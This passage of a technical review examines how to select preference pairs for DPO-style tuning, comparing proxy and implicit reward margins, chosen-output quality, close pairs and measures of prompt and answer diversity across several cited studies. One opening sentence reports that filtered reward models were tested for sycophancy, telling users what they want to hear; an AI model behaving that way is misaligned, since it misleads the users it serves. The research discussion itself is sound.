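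Length bias is also easier to handle than other biases, because the benchmark corrects for it. A reward model and a GPT-4 judge may both favor bulleted lists, flattery or a confident tone. Lin and colleagues tested their filtered reward models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and some other undesirable traits. These models showed the traits somewhat less than models trained on random subsets, although the results varied considerably with the share of pairs kept.

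### Large margins or better chosen outputs?

Even an accurate margin might not be what causes the gains. A margin can be large because the rejected output is terrible or because the chosen output is excellent, and these may not be equally useful. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that most of the benefit comes from the quality of the chosen output.

Their theory looks at where DPO ends up if it minimizes its loss completely. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of the chosen outputs for a prompt and $\pi_l$ that of the rejected outputs, and assume that the two are drawn independently. The tuned model is then

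$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

DPO makes an output more likely if it is common among the chosen outputs and rare among the rejected ones. If the chosen distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected distribution $\pi_l$ are identical, the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ is 1 everywhere and the model learns nothing, so some contrast is essential. Once there is enough contrast, replacing bad rejected outputs with worse ones mostly changes $\pi_l$ where $\pi_w$ is already close to zero, and the ratio there stays small. Better chosen outputs change what the model moves towards. In the special case where $\beta = 1$ and the rejected outputs come from the reference model, the formula reduces to $\pi_w$, and the tuned model imitates the chosen outputs.

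Pan and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had a length-controlled win rate of 12.7% before tuning. They used a reward model to rank five outputs for each UltraFeedback prompt. When the chosen output was always the best one, moving the rejected output from second-best down to worst raised the tuned model's win rate from 33.6% to 36.5%. When the rejected output was always the worst one, moving the chosen output from second-worst up to best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. Pairing the two best outputs, which gave the smallest margins in the first series, still produced most of the improvement that pairing the best with the worst did.

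They then built data sets that vary the average margin and the quality of the chosen outputs separately, and averaged each result over three runs. At similar margins, raising the quality of the chosen outputs added 7.1 to 8.7 points to the length-controlled win rate. When the chosen outputs were identical and only the rejected ones changed, a larger margin added 1.4 points in one comparison (33.0% against 31.6%) and 0.8 in the other (29.2% against 28.4%). The image test by Chen and colleagues did not separate these two factors, and these results suggest that the largest-margin pairs did better there mainly because their chosen images were better.

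However, it does not refute the argument from noisy labels. A reward model picked the chosen output in these data sets, so they contained few of the random label flips that a margin filter is meant to remove. They also left out near-ties, since the smallest average margin was 1.34 on that reward model's scale. In human-labeled data, where labels on the closest pairs may be little better than chance, a large margin could still be useful as a sign that the label is right.

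A developer who can generate new outputs would gain more from finding excellent chosen outputs than from finding worse ones to reject. A developer with a fixed collection of pairs has fewer options, because ranking pairs by the reward of the chosen output would mean comparing rewards across prompts. Ranking by margin avoids that comparison, but it can give a mediocre answer paired with a terrible one the same score as an excellent answer paired with a decent one.

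## The case for keeping pairs with small or middling margins

A pair with a large margin and a reliable label can still be of little use, because the model may already rank the better output higher. DPO weights each pair's gradient by $\sigma(-m)$, which falls from 0.50 at an implicit margin $m$ of 0 to 0.27 at 1 and 0.05 at 3. Ten pairs with an implicit margin of 3 therefore have about the same total weight as one pair with a margin of 0. With a fixed budget, it seems wasteful to fill the training set with pairs that the model already separates.

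This argument concerns the implicit margin, whereas the argument from noisy labels mostly concerns the true or proxy margin, so both can hold. For example, a pair might contain one correct and one wrong answer to a factual question, with preference tuning not yet having moved the model towards either. The proxy margin is large, so the label is probably right, and the implicit margin is near zero, so the pair has its full weight. Both arguments support keeping it. They conflict only when both margins are large, so that the label is reliable but the model has already learned it, or when both are small. Since Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two margins, the arguments should lead to the same choice for plenty of pairs.

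### How far the gradient argument goes

Every implicit margin is zero before DPO training, so DPO weights all pairs equally at the start. Researchers who select pairs in advance using another model's margins have to assume that the same pairs will be easy for the new model.

The weights also change slowly when $\beta$ is small. Several of the experiments below use a $\beta$ of 0.01. If training has pushed the two logarithms in the DPO loss 30 apart, which is a large change, the implicit margin is still only 0.3 and the weight is still 0.43. In a short run at that setting, DPO weights easy and hard pairs almost equally.

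The weight is only one factor in the size of the gradient, which for a single pair is

$$\beta\;\sigma(-m)\;\big\lVert \nabla_\theta\,[\ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_l)] \big\rVert .$$

The last factor measures how differently the two outputs depend on the model's parameters. If two answers are identical up to the last word, the terms for all the earlier words cancel and the factor is likely to be small. So a pair can have a small implicit margin, a weight of 0.50 and hardly any effect on the model. A large gradient isn't necessarily good either. The weight is highest, close to 1, when the model strongly prefers the rejected output, and a common reason for that is a wrong label.

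### Choosing which pairs to label

The gradient argument is most convincing before anyone has labelled the pairs, when the aim is to collect labels that the model can't predict. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) gave an early version of it in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*. They tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 UltraFeedback examples, then generated eight answers to each of 20,000 new instructions, which gave 28 possible pairs per instruction. In one set of runs, they took the pair with the smallest implicit margin for each instruction, the pair with the largest, or the first two answers. In another set, they started with one random pair per instruction and ranked these pairs across the whole collection. PairRM, a reward model that compares two answers, labelled the pairs in place of human annotators.

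In both sets of runs, pairs with the smallest margins gave better results on AlpacaEval 2 than random pairs, and pairs with the largest margins gave worse ones. In the second set, training on the 15,000 pairs with the smallest margins also worked better than training on all 20,000, while training on the 15,000 with the largest margins worked worse. Yang, Cui and colleagues then repeated the process for three rounds, with 5,000 new labels in each. The model trained on small-margin pairs improved every round, while the one trained on random pairs improved for a round or two and then got worse.

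The design favors close pairs in one respect, because PairRM is the ground truth and its labels are therefore correct by definition, even for near-ties. Human annotators would make more mistakes on close pairs and probably take longer, but the experiment treats every label as equally expensive. The experiments also used GPT-4 as a second judge of the results, which makes it less likely that the model had merely adapted to PairRM's quirks.

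It is also unclear that gradient weights explain the result. When the researchers chose the smallest margin for each instruction, the model's preference agreed with PairRM's label on 55% of pairs, which is close to chance. For the largest margins it agreed on only 63%, so the model was confidently wrong on more than a third of them. Suppose all those pairs had an implicit margin of 3 in either direction. Labelling would give 63% of them a weight of 0.05 and the other 37% a weight of 0.95, for an average of about 0.38, which is lower than 0.50 but still substantial. Something else must have made the largest-margin pairs worse than random ones. Yang, Cui and colleagues suggest overfitting to pairs on which the model is confident. Another possibility is that choosing the widest margins selects unusual answers, since the tuned model had also drifted furthest from the reference model on those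 pairs.

### Small implicit margins in labelled collections

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* applies the idea to pairs that already have labels. The researchers computed implicit margins with a preference-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using its earlier checkpoint as the reference model. They kept the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins and trained a different model of the same size on them. The table shows length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2 for four collections. SHP has human labels and the others have synthetic ones.

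| Collection | Random 10% | Lowest implicit margins, 10% | Full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 16.6 | 17.9 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 19.6 | 20.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 17.5 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 18.6 | 19.9 | 18.7 |

The selected pairs beat random ones on all four collections, by 0.9 to 1.3 points. At win rates near 18%, sampling error alone can be about 1.4 points, so each lead is weak evidence on its own, though the fact that all four are in the same direction adds some support. On Skywork, the random subset also beat the full data, so part of the selected pairs' advantage over full-data training there does not come from the selection rule.

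The paper also tests the easy-pairs method of Gao and colleagues, which did no better than random selection on any of the four datasets by this measure. This is a poor test of their proposal, because they recommended keeping about half the pairs or more, and the comparison kept 10%. The paper also describes their method as selecting by policy margin and reward-model uncertainty, but Gao and colleagues used validation loss.

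A larger problem is that the rule ranks pairs by signed margin and keeps the lowest, so it selects negative margins first. The paper's theory assumes that implicit margins are zero or positive, and the paper calls negative ones undesirable because they suggest a reversed preference. If the selecting model disagrees with the labels on at least 10% of a collection, the whole subset consists of disagreements. That is quite likely, given how often the model in the previous experiment disagreed with PairRM. The selected pairs may therefore be ones that the selecting model gets wrong rather than the borderline cases that the paper describes.

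These results are hard to reconcile with those of Deng and colleagues, who found that training on the pairs with the most negative implicit margins was disastrous. One difference is that Deng and colleagues used a smaller share of each dataset, only 2,000 pairs. The size of the share does seem to matter. When the researchers trained reward models on SHP, accuracy on RewardBench, a set of output pairs in which the better one is known, was 70.6% with the lowest tenth of the pairs but only 62.8% with the lowest twentieth. A twentieth of SHP is still about 19,000 pairs, three times as many as a tenth of UltraFeedback, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the drop. More plausibly, many of the lowest-ranked pairs are mislabeled.

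The answers selected by implicit margin were also longer than average, which could explain roughly a quarter of the method's gain over random selection. Choosing the longest 10% of Skywork pairs gave a RewardBench accuracy of 73.0%, compared with 71.9% for random selection and 75.9% for selection by implicit margin.

### Alignment potential

A natural way to combine the two arguments is to look for pairs with a large proxy margin and a small implicit one. Huang and colleagues call the difference between them the alignment potential:

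$$M_{AP} = |m_{\text{proxy}}| - |m_{\text{implicit}}|.$$

If a model fitted the reward perfectly, its implicit margin on every pair would equal the reward margin. The proxy margin can therefore serve as a target, and the alignment potential estimates how far the model is from it.

With two pairs to choose from, this measure always selects the same pair as at least one of the simpler rules. If one pair has both the larger proxy margin and the smaller implicit margin, it also has the higher alignment potential. With three pairs, each rule can select a different one, as the following made-up numbers show.

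| Pair | Proxy margin | Implicit margin | Alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Selecting for the largest proxy margin gives pair A, which the model has mostly learned. Selecting for the smallest implicit margin gives pair C, whose outputs are nearly equal and whose label is doubtful. Selecting for alignment potential gives pair B, which has a fairly clear label and whose outputs the model barely separates.

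The choice of pair depends on the relative scale of the two margins. Multiplying the implicit margins by 0.1 gives pair A the highest score, while multiplying them by 10 gives pair C the highest score. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this scale needs tuning and leave an automatic method to future work.

The formula deliberately departs from the theory by using absolute values. Without them, the score would be highest when the reward model strongly prefers one output and the language model strongly prefers the other. For example, the mislabelled question about Zulu soldiers has a signed difference of 11.7, nearly seven times the average for the collection. With absolute values, its score drops to 0.7, below the average of about 1.3, and the pair is unlikely to be selected. Huang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to judge the top 10% of pairs under each version, and it agreed with the labels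 noticeably more often when the formula used absolute values. However, the rule also passes over pairs on which the language model is confidently wrong, and the model could learn the most from those.

In the main test, they kept the 40% of pairs with the highest alignment potential from variants of UltraFeedback and tuned two models with SimPO. This selection beat a random subset of the same size on the length-controlled win rate, by 2.5 points for Llama-3-8B and 6.2 for Gemma-2-9B. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark that uses a language model as judge, the leads were 4.7 and 7.1 points. Selection by alignment potential also beat selection by either margin alone, including in a run with DPO and one with a different reward model. The gradient argument fits SimPO better than DPO, because SimPO's implicit margins, and so its gradient weights, differ from pair to pair before training starts.

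A second set of experiments gave less consistent results. Huang and colleagues used the model to rewrite prompts, generated new pairs for them and added the best 10,000 to an existing set. For Llama-3-8B with SimPO, adding pairs selected by alignment potential gave a length-controlled win rate of 43.8%, compared with 41.1% for pairs selected by proxy margin and 35.8% for unselected UltraFeedback pairs. With DPO, pairs selected by alignment potential still did better than those selected by proxy margin (42.8% against 40.0%), but about the same as unselected pairs (42.7%).

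They also prove that always training on the pair furthest from its target takes less than half as many steps as sampling pairs at random. The proof assumes that the true reward is known and that the loss uses exact preference probabilities instead of single labels. It also ranks pairs by the distance between the two signed margins, not by the formula they use in practice. The proof shows why unlearned pairs speed up training without noise, a much easier situation than the one the formula was designed for.

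### Why the worst output may be a bad choice

The case for smaller margins has so far concerned implicit margins, but there is also some evidence that proxy margins can be too large. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied the usual practice of pairing the best and worst of several sampled answers. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate rose from 45.2% with five samples per prompt to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400, even though more samples should improve the chosen answers and widen the margins.

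To find out why, they generated 200 answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards for that prompt. They then picked seven answers: those with the highest and lowest rewards, and those with rewards closest to $\mu$, $\mu \pm \sigma$ and $\mu \pm 2\sigma$. These make 21 possible pairs, and they ran DPO on each kind of pair separately for four models. In most cases, pairing a chosen answer at $\mu + 2\sigma$ with a rejected answer at $\mu - 2\sigma$ worked best.

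The next table comes from a follow-up with 400 answers per prompt. The chosen output is always the best answer, so only the rejected output changes. This avoids the problem of the earlier image test, where the quality of the chosen output changed along with the margin.

| Rejected output | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| $\mu + 2\sigma$ | 28.4 |
| $\mu + \sigma$ | 42.3 |
| $\mu$ | 48.2 |
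| $\mu - \sigma$ | 48.3 |
| $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 49.1 |
| Worst answer | 42.0 |

Very small margins do badly here, even though the chosen output is excellent. Pairing the best answer with one at $\mu + 2\sigma$ improved on the untuned model's win rate of 23.8%, but by far less than any other choice of rejected output did. Moving the rejected output between $\mu$ and $\mu - 2\sigma$ made almost no difference, so the recommended $\mu - 2\sigma$ is not clearly better than the mean. The drop from using the worst answer as the rejected output is much too large to be sampling error.

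Xiao and colleagues attribute this drop to saturation. As the number of samples grows, the gap between the best and worst rewards widens, the logistic function flattens out and the model stops learning from the pair. Their derivation mixes up the two margins, because it puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, which contains only implicit margins. The training curves are better evidence. Pairs of best and worst answers reached the lowest loss of the six kinds compared, so the model evidently separated these pairs easily, and their gradients must have shrunk as it did so.

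Saturation should set in gradually, but the drop is abrupt. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 400 answers lie about three standard deviations from the mean. Moving the rejected output from $\mu$ to $\mu - 2\sigma$ then widens the margin from about 3 to 5 standard deviations and changes performance little, while widening it by one more standard deviation lowers performance by seven points. The worst of 400 answers may be a strange one, perhaps garbled or off the subject, that teaches the model to avoid something it hardly ever does. If so, selection should exclude such outputs but need not avoid wide margins in general.

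This also explains why the result doesn't contradict the successes of large margins on text. The standard variants of UltraFeedback pair the best and worst of only five answers, which under a normal distribution lie a little over one standard deviation on either side of the mean. Even the wide margins there rarely involve the extremes that Xiao and colleagues found harmful. Their own recipe keeps the rejected output within this range by taking the worst of five answers, but picks the chosen output from all the samples. Performance rose as they increased the number of samples from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop at the end for one of the four models. That fits the finding by Pan and colleagues that improving the chosen output matters more than making the rejected one worse.

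### Using close pairs differently

There are ways to limit the harm that close pairs do besides discarding them. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* traces much of that harm to likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of both outputs. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two outputs' log-probabilities. If the chosen output's log-probability falls by 5 and the rejected output's falls by 8, the loss improves as much as if the chosen output's had risen by 3 and the rejected output's had not changed. When two outputs share most of their wording, it is difficult to lower the probability of one without also lowering that of the other.

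The paper's method, MixDPO, sorts the pairs in UltraFeedback by the difference between their two outputs' ratings. It first runs DPO on the pairs with a difference of at least 0.5, from the largest difference to the smallest. It then uses the other 7,387 pairs, about 12% of the dataset, for supervised fine-tuning, training the model to reproduce the chosen output. This directly raises the chosen output's probability, so displacement can't occur on these pairs.

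On AlpacaEval 2, MixDPO had a length-controlled win rate of 14.4% with Llama-3-8B, compared with 9.4% for ordinary DPO, and 7.7% with Mistral-7B, compared with 5.1%. It also had a higher length-controlled win rate than a run that had the same DPO stage but then dropped the close pairs instead of fine-tuning on them, which is the fairest comparison. On Arena-Hard, however, MixDPO did worse than DPO with Llama (16.6% against 20.4%) and about the same with Mistral.

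The benefit also seems fragile. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 1 reduced Llama's length-controlled win rate to 6.5%. At 1.5, which sends about half the collection to supervised fine-tuning, the win rate was 3.8%, almost the same as before any preference tuning. In another test, the researchers swapped the closest tenth of the pairs with the next closest tenth, and the win rate fell to 8.7%, below ordinary DPO. Sorting pairs by a reward model's scores instead of the original ratings gave 7.1%, although that run also used a lower learning rate.

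MixDPO uses close pairs for supervised fine-tuning, which trains on the chosen output and ignores the rejected one. The model therefore learns that an answer is good but not why it is slightly better than the alternative. Continuous-Utility DPO instead samples pairs with weak margins to teach these fine distinctions.

### What a strict filter removes

The clearest sign that difficult pairs contain something easy ones lack comes from the reward-model experiments in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. A reward model trained on the 10% of Skywork pairs with the lowest implicit margins got 77.9% right on Chat-Hard, a section of RewardBench made up of deliberately tricky comparisons between chat answers. Training on a random 10% gave 64.3%, and training on all the pairs gave 68.9%. Low-margin selection also beat random selection on Chat-Hard with the other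 three collections.

The same reward model scored only 61.4% on reasoning, slightly below the random subset's 63.4% and far below the 83.5% for full data. On RLHFlow, selecting difficult pairs also did worse than random selection on reasoning, by nearly six points. So a subset made up only of difficult pairs has its own weaknesses, which an average score can hide.

A proxy filter can also remove pairs whose answers differ greatly in quality but get similar scores from the reward model. Suppose two answers about a medicine are identical except that one gives the wrong dose. A reward model that responds mainly to tone and structure may score them almost equally. A rule that keeps the largest proxy margins will then drop this pair, and the training data loses an example of an important error. Reading a sample of the discarded pairs would be a quick way to check for this.

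Pairs with small margins become more important as a model improves. Early in tuning, the model still produces plainly bad answers, and pairs with large margins teach it to avoid them. Later, most of its answers are acceptable, and the remaining choices are between a good answer and a slightly better one. Pairs with obvious failures then resemble its output less and less. The three-round experiment by Yang, Cui and colleagues is consistent with this, since only the model trained on small margins was still improving in the last round.

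A margin cutoff also affects some kinds of prompt more than others. If a model answers simple requests well nearly every time, two of its answers to the same simple request will seldom differ much in reward, while a difficult coding task may produce one program that works and one that doesn't. A single cutoff for the whole collection will then keep many coding pairs and few pairs from simple requests, even though nobody meant to select by subject.

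## What diversity means for a set of preference pairs

Researchers who select preference pairs for diversity use the word in different senses. It can mean that the prompts cover many subjects, or that the outputs differ in content and style from one pair to the next. It can also mean that the pairs' difference vectors point in different directions. A difference vector is the features of the chosen output minus those of the rejected output, so it represents what a pair teaches the model. Diversity can also refer to how much the two outputs within a single pair differ. A set can be diverse in one of these senses but not in another.

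### Varied prompts that teach one lesson

Suppose a collection has prompts about tax law, bread and football, and in every pair the two answers are equally accurate and polite but the chosen one is longer. If the features are length, accuracy and politeness, every difference vector is roughly (1, 0, 0). The model learns only that longer is better, however many subjects the prompts cover.

A set of pairs with no prompt diversity can still teach a model different things. For example, four pairs could all have the prompt "Explain vaccines to a ten-year-old" and each teach the model to avoid a different fault, if one rejected answer contains a factual error, another uses difficult words, another is condescending, and the last goes off topic.

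In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) give a real case of the first problem. For each of the 60,000 prompts in UltraFeedback, they labelled a stronger model's answer as chosen and a weaker model's as rejected, without checking which was better. A 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model tuned on these pairs began to use more emojis, bold text and bullet points, which were more common in the stronger model's answers. Its win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 8.9% to 6.7%. When a reward model labelled the same pairs instead, the win rate rose to 10.6%. Both runs used the same prompts and answers, so prompt diversity can't explain the gap.

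The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a partial safeguard. For general helpfulness data, the developers keep pairs whose scores differ by at least 2 on a ten-point scale, but they drop a pair if one answer has more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. This limits the length difference within each pair, but the chosen answer could still be 40% longer in every pair, so it also helps to count how often the longer answer is chosen.

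### Measuring the spread of prompts

The simplest way to keep a subset diverse is to cap the number of pairs per prompt. Yang and colleagues allow five and double the limit if they can't otherwise select enough pairs. Pick-a-Pic needs a cap because the preferred image stays on screen for the next comparison. One excellent image can beat several poor ones in a row, and a rule that keeps large margins may select all of those pairs. With a cap of five, a subset of 5,000 pairs contains at least 1,000 prompts, though a slightly reworded prompt counts as a new one.

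Clustering can catch prompts that are rewordings of each other. An embedding model turns each prompt into a vector, with similar meanings close together, and an algorithm such as k-means divides the vectors into a fixed number of groups. The selector then takes the same number of prompts from each group. The entropy $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, where $p_j$ is the share of prompts in group $j$, measures how evenly a subset is spread across the groups. Four groups of equal size give an entropy of 1.39, while shares of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5% give 0.59. Entropy depends only on these shares, so 25 copies of one prompt count the same as 25 different prompts in the same group. Taking equal numbers also gives a small group of unusual prompts as many places as a large group of common ones.

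Nearest-neighbour entropy avoids fixed groups. If prompts are crowded together, each has a close neighbour, and if they are spread out, the neighbours are far away. Apart from constants, the estimate for $n$ prompts $c_1,\dots,c_n$ is

$$\hat{H} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log d_k(c_i),$$

where $d_k(c_i)$ is the distance from prompt $c_i$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. To see how it works, suppose each embedding is a single number and $k$ is 1.

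| Positions of the four prompts | Distances to nearest neighbour | Average logarithm | Average distance over all pairs of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3, 7 | 1, 1, 2, 4 | 0.52 | 3.8 |
| 0, 0.1, 7, 7.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | −2.30 | 4.7 |

The second set contains two prompts, each with a near-copy, and its nearest-neighbour entropy is much lower. Its average distance between pairs of prompts is higher, because the large gap in the middle outweighs the small distances between near-copies. The logarithm can also penalise duplication too heavily. Two identical prompts have a distance of zero, which sends the estimate to minus infinity when $k$ is 1, so one has to remove exact copies first.

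### Why a score computed once can fail

The entropy depends on which prompts are in the subset, and finding the subset with the highest entropy is infeasible for a large collection. Yang and colleagues therefore compute $\log d_k$ once for each prompt, using its neighbours in the whole pool. They add this to the pair's other scores and keep the pairs with the highest totals. This method is fast, but it measures how isolated a prompt is in the pool rather than how much diversity it adds to the prompts already selected.

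Consider a pool with prompts at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 20 and 20.1, and let $k$ be 2. The prompts at 20 and 20.1 are near-copies, but each has its second-nearest neighbour at 4, about 16 away. No other prompt has a second-nearest neighbour more than 2 away, so with a budget of two prompts, this score selects both near-copies. In general, near-copies in an isolated group can all score highly if the group has no more than $k$ members. If $k$ is 1, the near-copies instead have the two lowest scores, so a subset of five would include neither and leave out their subject.

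Outliers also get high scores. A prompt made of random keystrokes is far from everything else, so it gets a high score, just like a sensible question on a rare subject.

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, account for earlier choices when they select pairs for human labelling. They too compute the distances once, but after every choice they update a count of the selected prompts within each candidate's $k$-neighbour distance. A higher count lowers the candidate's score. This only partly solves the problem. In the example above, selecting 20.1 lowers the score of 20 by 1, but 20 led the next-best prompts by 2.1, so it is still chosen next. The formula also divides the penalty by the number of dimensions in the embedding. With 1,000 dimensions, the first selected neighbour lowers a candidate's score by only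 0.001, though distances between prompts also tend to be more alike in such embeddings.

Another approach measures each candidate's distance to the prompts already selected. K-center-greedy repeatedly takes the candidate farthest from its nearest selected prompt. Once it has selected 20.1, it takes 0 next and leaves 20 until last. *Data-DPO* (2026) also computes each example's diversity gain relative to the set selected so far, although it selects general training examples rather than preference pairs. These rules avoid near-copies, but k-center-greedy favors outliers.

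It is not obvious which diversity measure best predicts a model's performance. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (Yang, Nan and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 measures on 53 training sets of 10,000 examples each, using Llama-3-8B. Measures based on distance scored sets of widely separated examples too high and sets chosen by k-means too low. Models trained on the k-means sets performed well, although those sets included more examples from crowded regions. Maths and coding prompts lie close together in an embedding, but two neighbouring problems may need different solutions.

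The researchers' own measure, NovelSum, gives more weight to near neighbours and increases distances in crowded regions. Its correlation with performance was 0.97, but some training sets contained many deliberate duplicates, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. The best selection rule also depended on the model, with k-means working best for Llama and k-center-greedy for Qwen. These experiments used supervised instruction tuning instead of preference pairs, and the researchers removed anomalous examples beforehand, so the results provide little evidence about the danger of outliers.

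### Arguments for and against adding diversity

The main argument for diversity is that large margins are common on a few kinds of prompt, such as difficult coding tasks, so selecting by margin alone can fill the set with those prompts. Yang and colleagues argue that large-margin pairs cluster on certain prompts or families of prompts. In their data, two of three diversity measures fell when they selected by margin alone, though the third rose. Once a model has learned what it can from the first few hundred similar pairs, more of them add little, and the model may do poorly on subjects that were left out.

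The same thing happens with other scores that rate each pair separately. Melo and colleagues note that an earlier attempt to select pairs by the reward model's uncertainty did no better than random selection, and they think this was partly because it chose redundant pairs. Their method, which combines uncertainty with prompt entropy, needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on Reddit summaries and 68% fewer on news summaries. It also did better than methods that add randomness to the uncertainty score but have no diversity term. This is good evidence for using diversity to choose which pairs to label, but only indirect evidence about tuning a generator on labelled pairs, because they were training reward models.

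A random subset already has roughly the same mix of prompts as the pool, so a diversity term is useful mainly for undoing the narrowing that a margin filter causes. A term stronger than this requires pushes the subset towards rare prompts, some of which are rare because they are garbled or because hardly anyone needs an answer to them. Reward models have also seen few rare prompts, so their margins are probably least reliable there. Deng and colleagues suspected this problem when selecting pairs with large proxy margins did no better than random selection on unfamiliar dialogues. Yang, Nan and colleagues cite earlier work in which diversity-based selection sometimes did worse than random selection.

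Selecting for diversity has drawbacks even when every prompt is sensible. If the number of pairs is fixed, each pair selected for its unusual prompt replaces one with a larger margin. The pair may also be irrelevant to the model's intended use, since a coding assistant gains little from pairs about poetry. A developer who knows what users will ask would probably do better to choose a similar mix of prompts than to make the prompts as varied as possible.

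### Varied answers and varied margins

Three methods use diversity to mean something other than coverage of content. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) aims to make the tuned model give more varied answers to the same prompt. It samples a pool of outputs for each prompt and scores them with a reward model. The chosen output is the most unusual of those with rewards near the top, and the rejected output is the most typical of those with rewards near the bottom. The method measures how unusual an output is by its probability under the model, by how common its words are, or by a language model's judgment. A setting controls how far from the top and bottom a reward may be, and loosening it increases variety but can shrink the reward margin.

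One of their experiments has no prompt diversity because it uses a single prompt, which asks for a random person's first name, birthplace and job. Every correctly formatted answer gets the same reward, so most of the pairs have a margin of zero, and the model learns only that a rare answer is better than a common one from them. Before tuning, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model generated the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. On average, 24% of the names, places and jobs it generated were distinct. Ordinary DPO with freshly generated outputs reduced this to 9%, while their method raised it to 54%.

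*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) has a similar aim. Each output is a list of answers. The chosen list expresses the same meaning in different words, and the rejected list repeats itself.

Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026) vary the margins within each training batch as part of *RMO* (Reward Margin Optimization), which also includes a filter and an extra loss term. They sort the pairs by the difference between the two outputs' log-probabilities under the model and deal them out in turn, so that every batch gets small and large values. They then swap pairs between batches whenever this increases the total variance within batches. The batching keeps every pair and doesn't depend on what the pairs are about.

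On four small models tuned on Anthropic's HH dialogues, these batches gave length-controlled win rates 2.1 to 3.9 points higher than random batches. The size of the gain is hard to explain, because the variance of margins within batches rose by only 7% to 8%. Minimizing that variance cut it by about 97% relative to random batches, yet the win rate fell by only 0.3 to 4.3 points, and by less than 1.1 for three of the four models. If varied margins were responsible for the gain, one would expect the much larger change in variance to have the larger effect. Some of the gain may be sampling error, which is about 1.75 points for the raw win rates.

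### Large margins with small distances

The remaining kind of diversity is the distance between the two outputs of a pair, and here there is a case for having less of it. If two answers differ in correctness, tone, layout and length all at once, the label doesn't show which difference mattered. Huang and Goyal therefore divide the reward margin by the distance between the outputs. Their measure, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM), is

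$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(m_{\text{proxy}}) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}.$$

Here $e$ is the edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one output into the other, and $p$ is the absolute difference between the two outputs' log-probabilities under the reference model. The proxy margins in the paper's data averaged only about 0.01 to 0.04, where $\sigma$ is almost linear, so DCRM is roughly proportional to the margin divided by the distance. A pair with a margin of 0.02 and a distance of 100 scores about 2.5 times as high as one with a margin of 0.04 and a distance of 500.

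Across the data sets they built, average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the improvement in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval. The correlation was 0.43 for the reward margin alone, −0.51 for edit distance and −0.55 for the difference in log-probability. These correlations partly reflect where the outputs came from, because pairs of the tuned model's own outputs had some of the highest DCRM values, and training on a model's own outputs may help for other reasons.

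A second experiment controls for this by choosing different pairs from the same pool of outputs. For each prompt, Huang and Goyal selected either the pair with the largest margin or the pair with the highest DCRM. The table gives the length-controlled win rates in per cent.

| Tuned model | Source of the outputs | Largest margin | Highest DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | The model itself | 22.4 | 22.4 |
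| Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | 15.5 | 17.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | Two other models | 16.2 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | The model itself | 22.8 | 24.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Mistral-7B | 19.4 | 21.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Two other models | 21.7 | 24.5 |
| Gemma-2B | The model itself | 27.0 | 28.1 |
| Gemma-2B | Mistral-7B | 23.0 | 26.7 |
| Gemma-2B | Two other models | 24.4 | 26.1 |

DCRM did better in eight of the nine comparisons and about the same in the other, with an average gain of 1.8 points. Sampling error is about 1.4 points for a win rate near 20%, so the consistency is more convincing than any single result. The exact formula matters less, since leaving out the edit distance raised the win rate to 24.0% for Llama-2 tuned on its own outputs. But leaving out the margin, which means choosing the most similar outputs, lowered it to 14.8%, not far above the untuned model's 12.6%.

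*REAL* (2024) reports better alignment and fewer label errors from choosing dissimilar outputs, which seems to conflict with DCRM. But REAL selects pairs before they are labelled, without using a reward margin. Very similar outputs are hard to rank, so distance is a rough substitute for the margin at that stage. DCRM applies after a reward model has supplied the margin, when extra distance is more likely to consist of irrelevant differences. Choosing the most similar outputs without regard to margin gave poor results, which fits this explanation.

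DCRM does conflict with a preference for long difference vectors. Suppose that the true reward is linear, with weights $\omega^*$, and that a pair has difference vector $\delta$. Its reward margin is

$$m = \|\delta\|\,\|\omega^*\|\cos\alpha,$$

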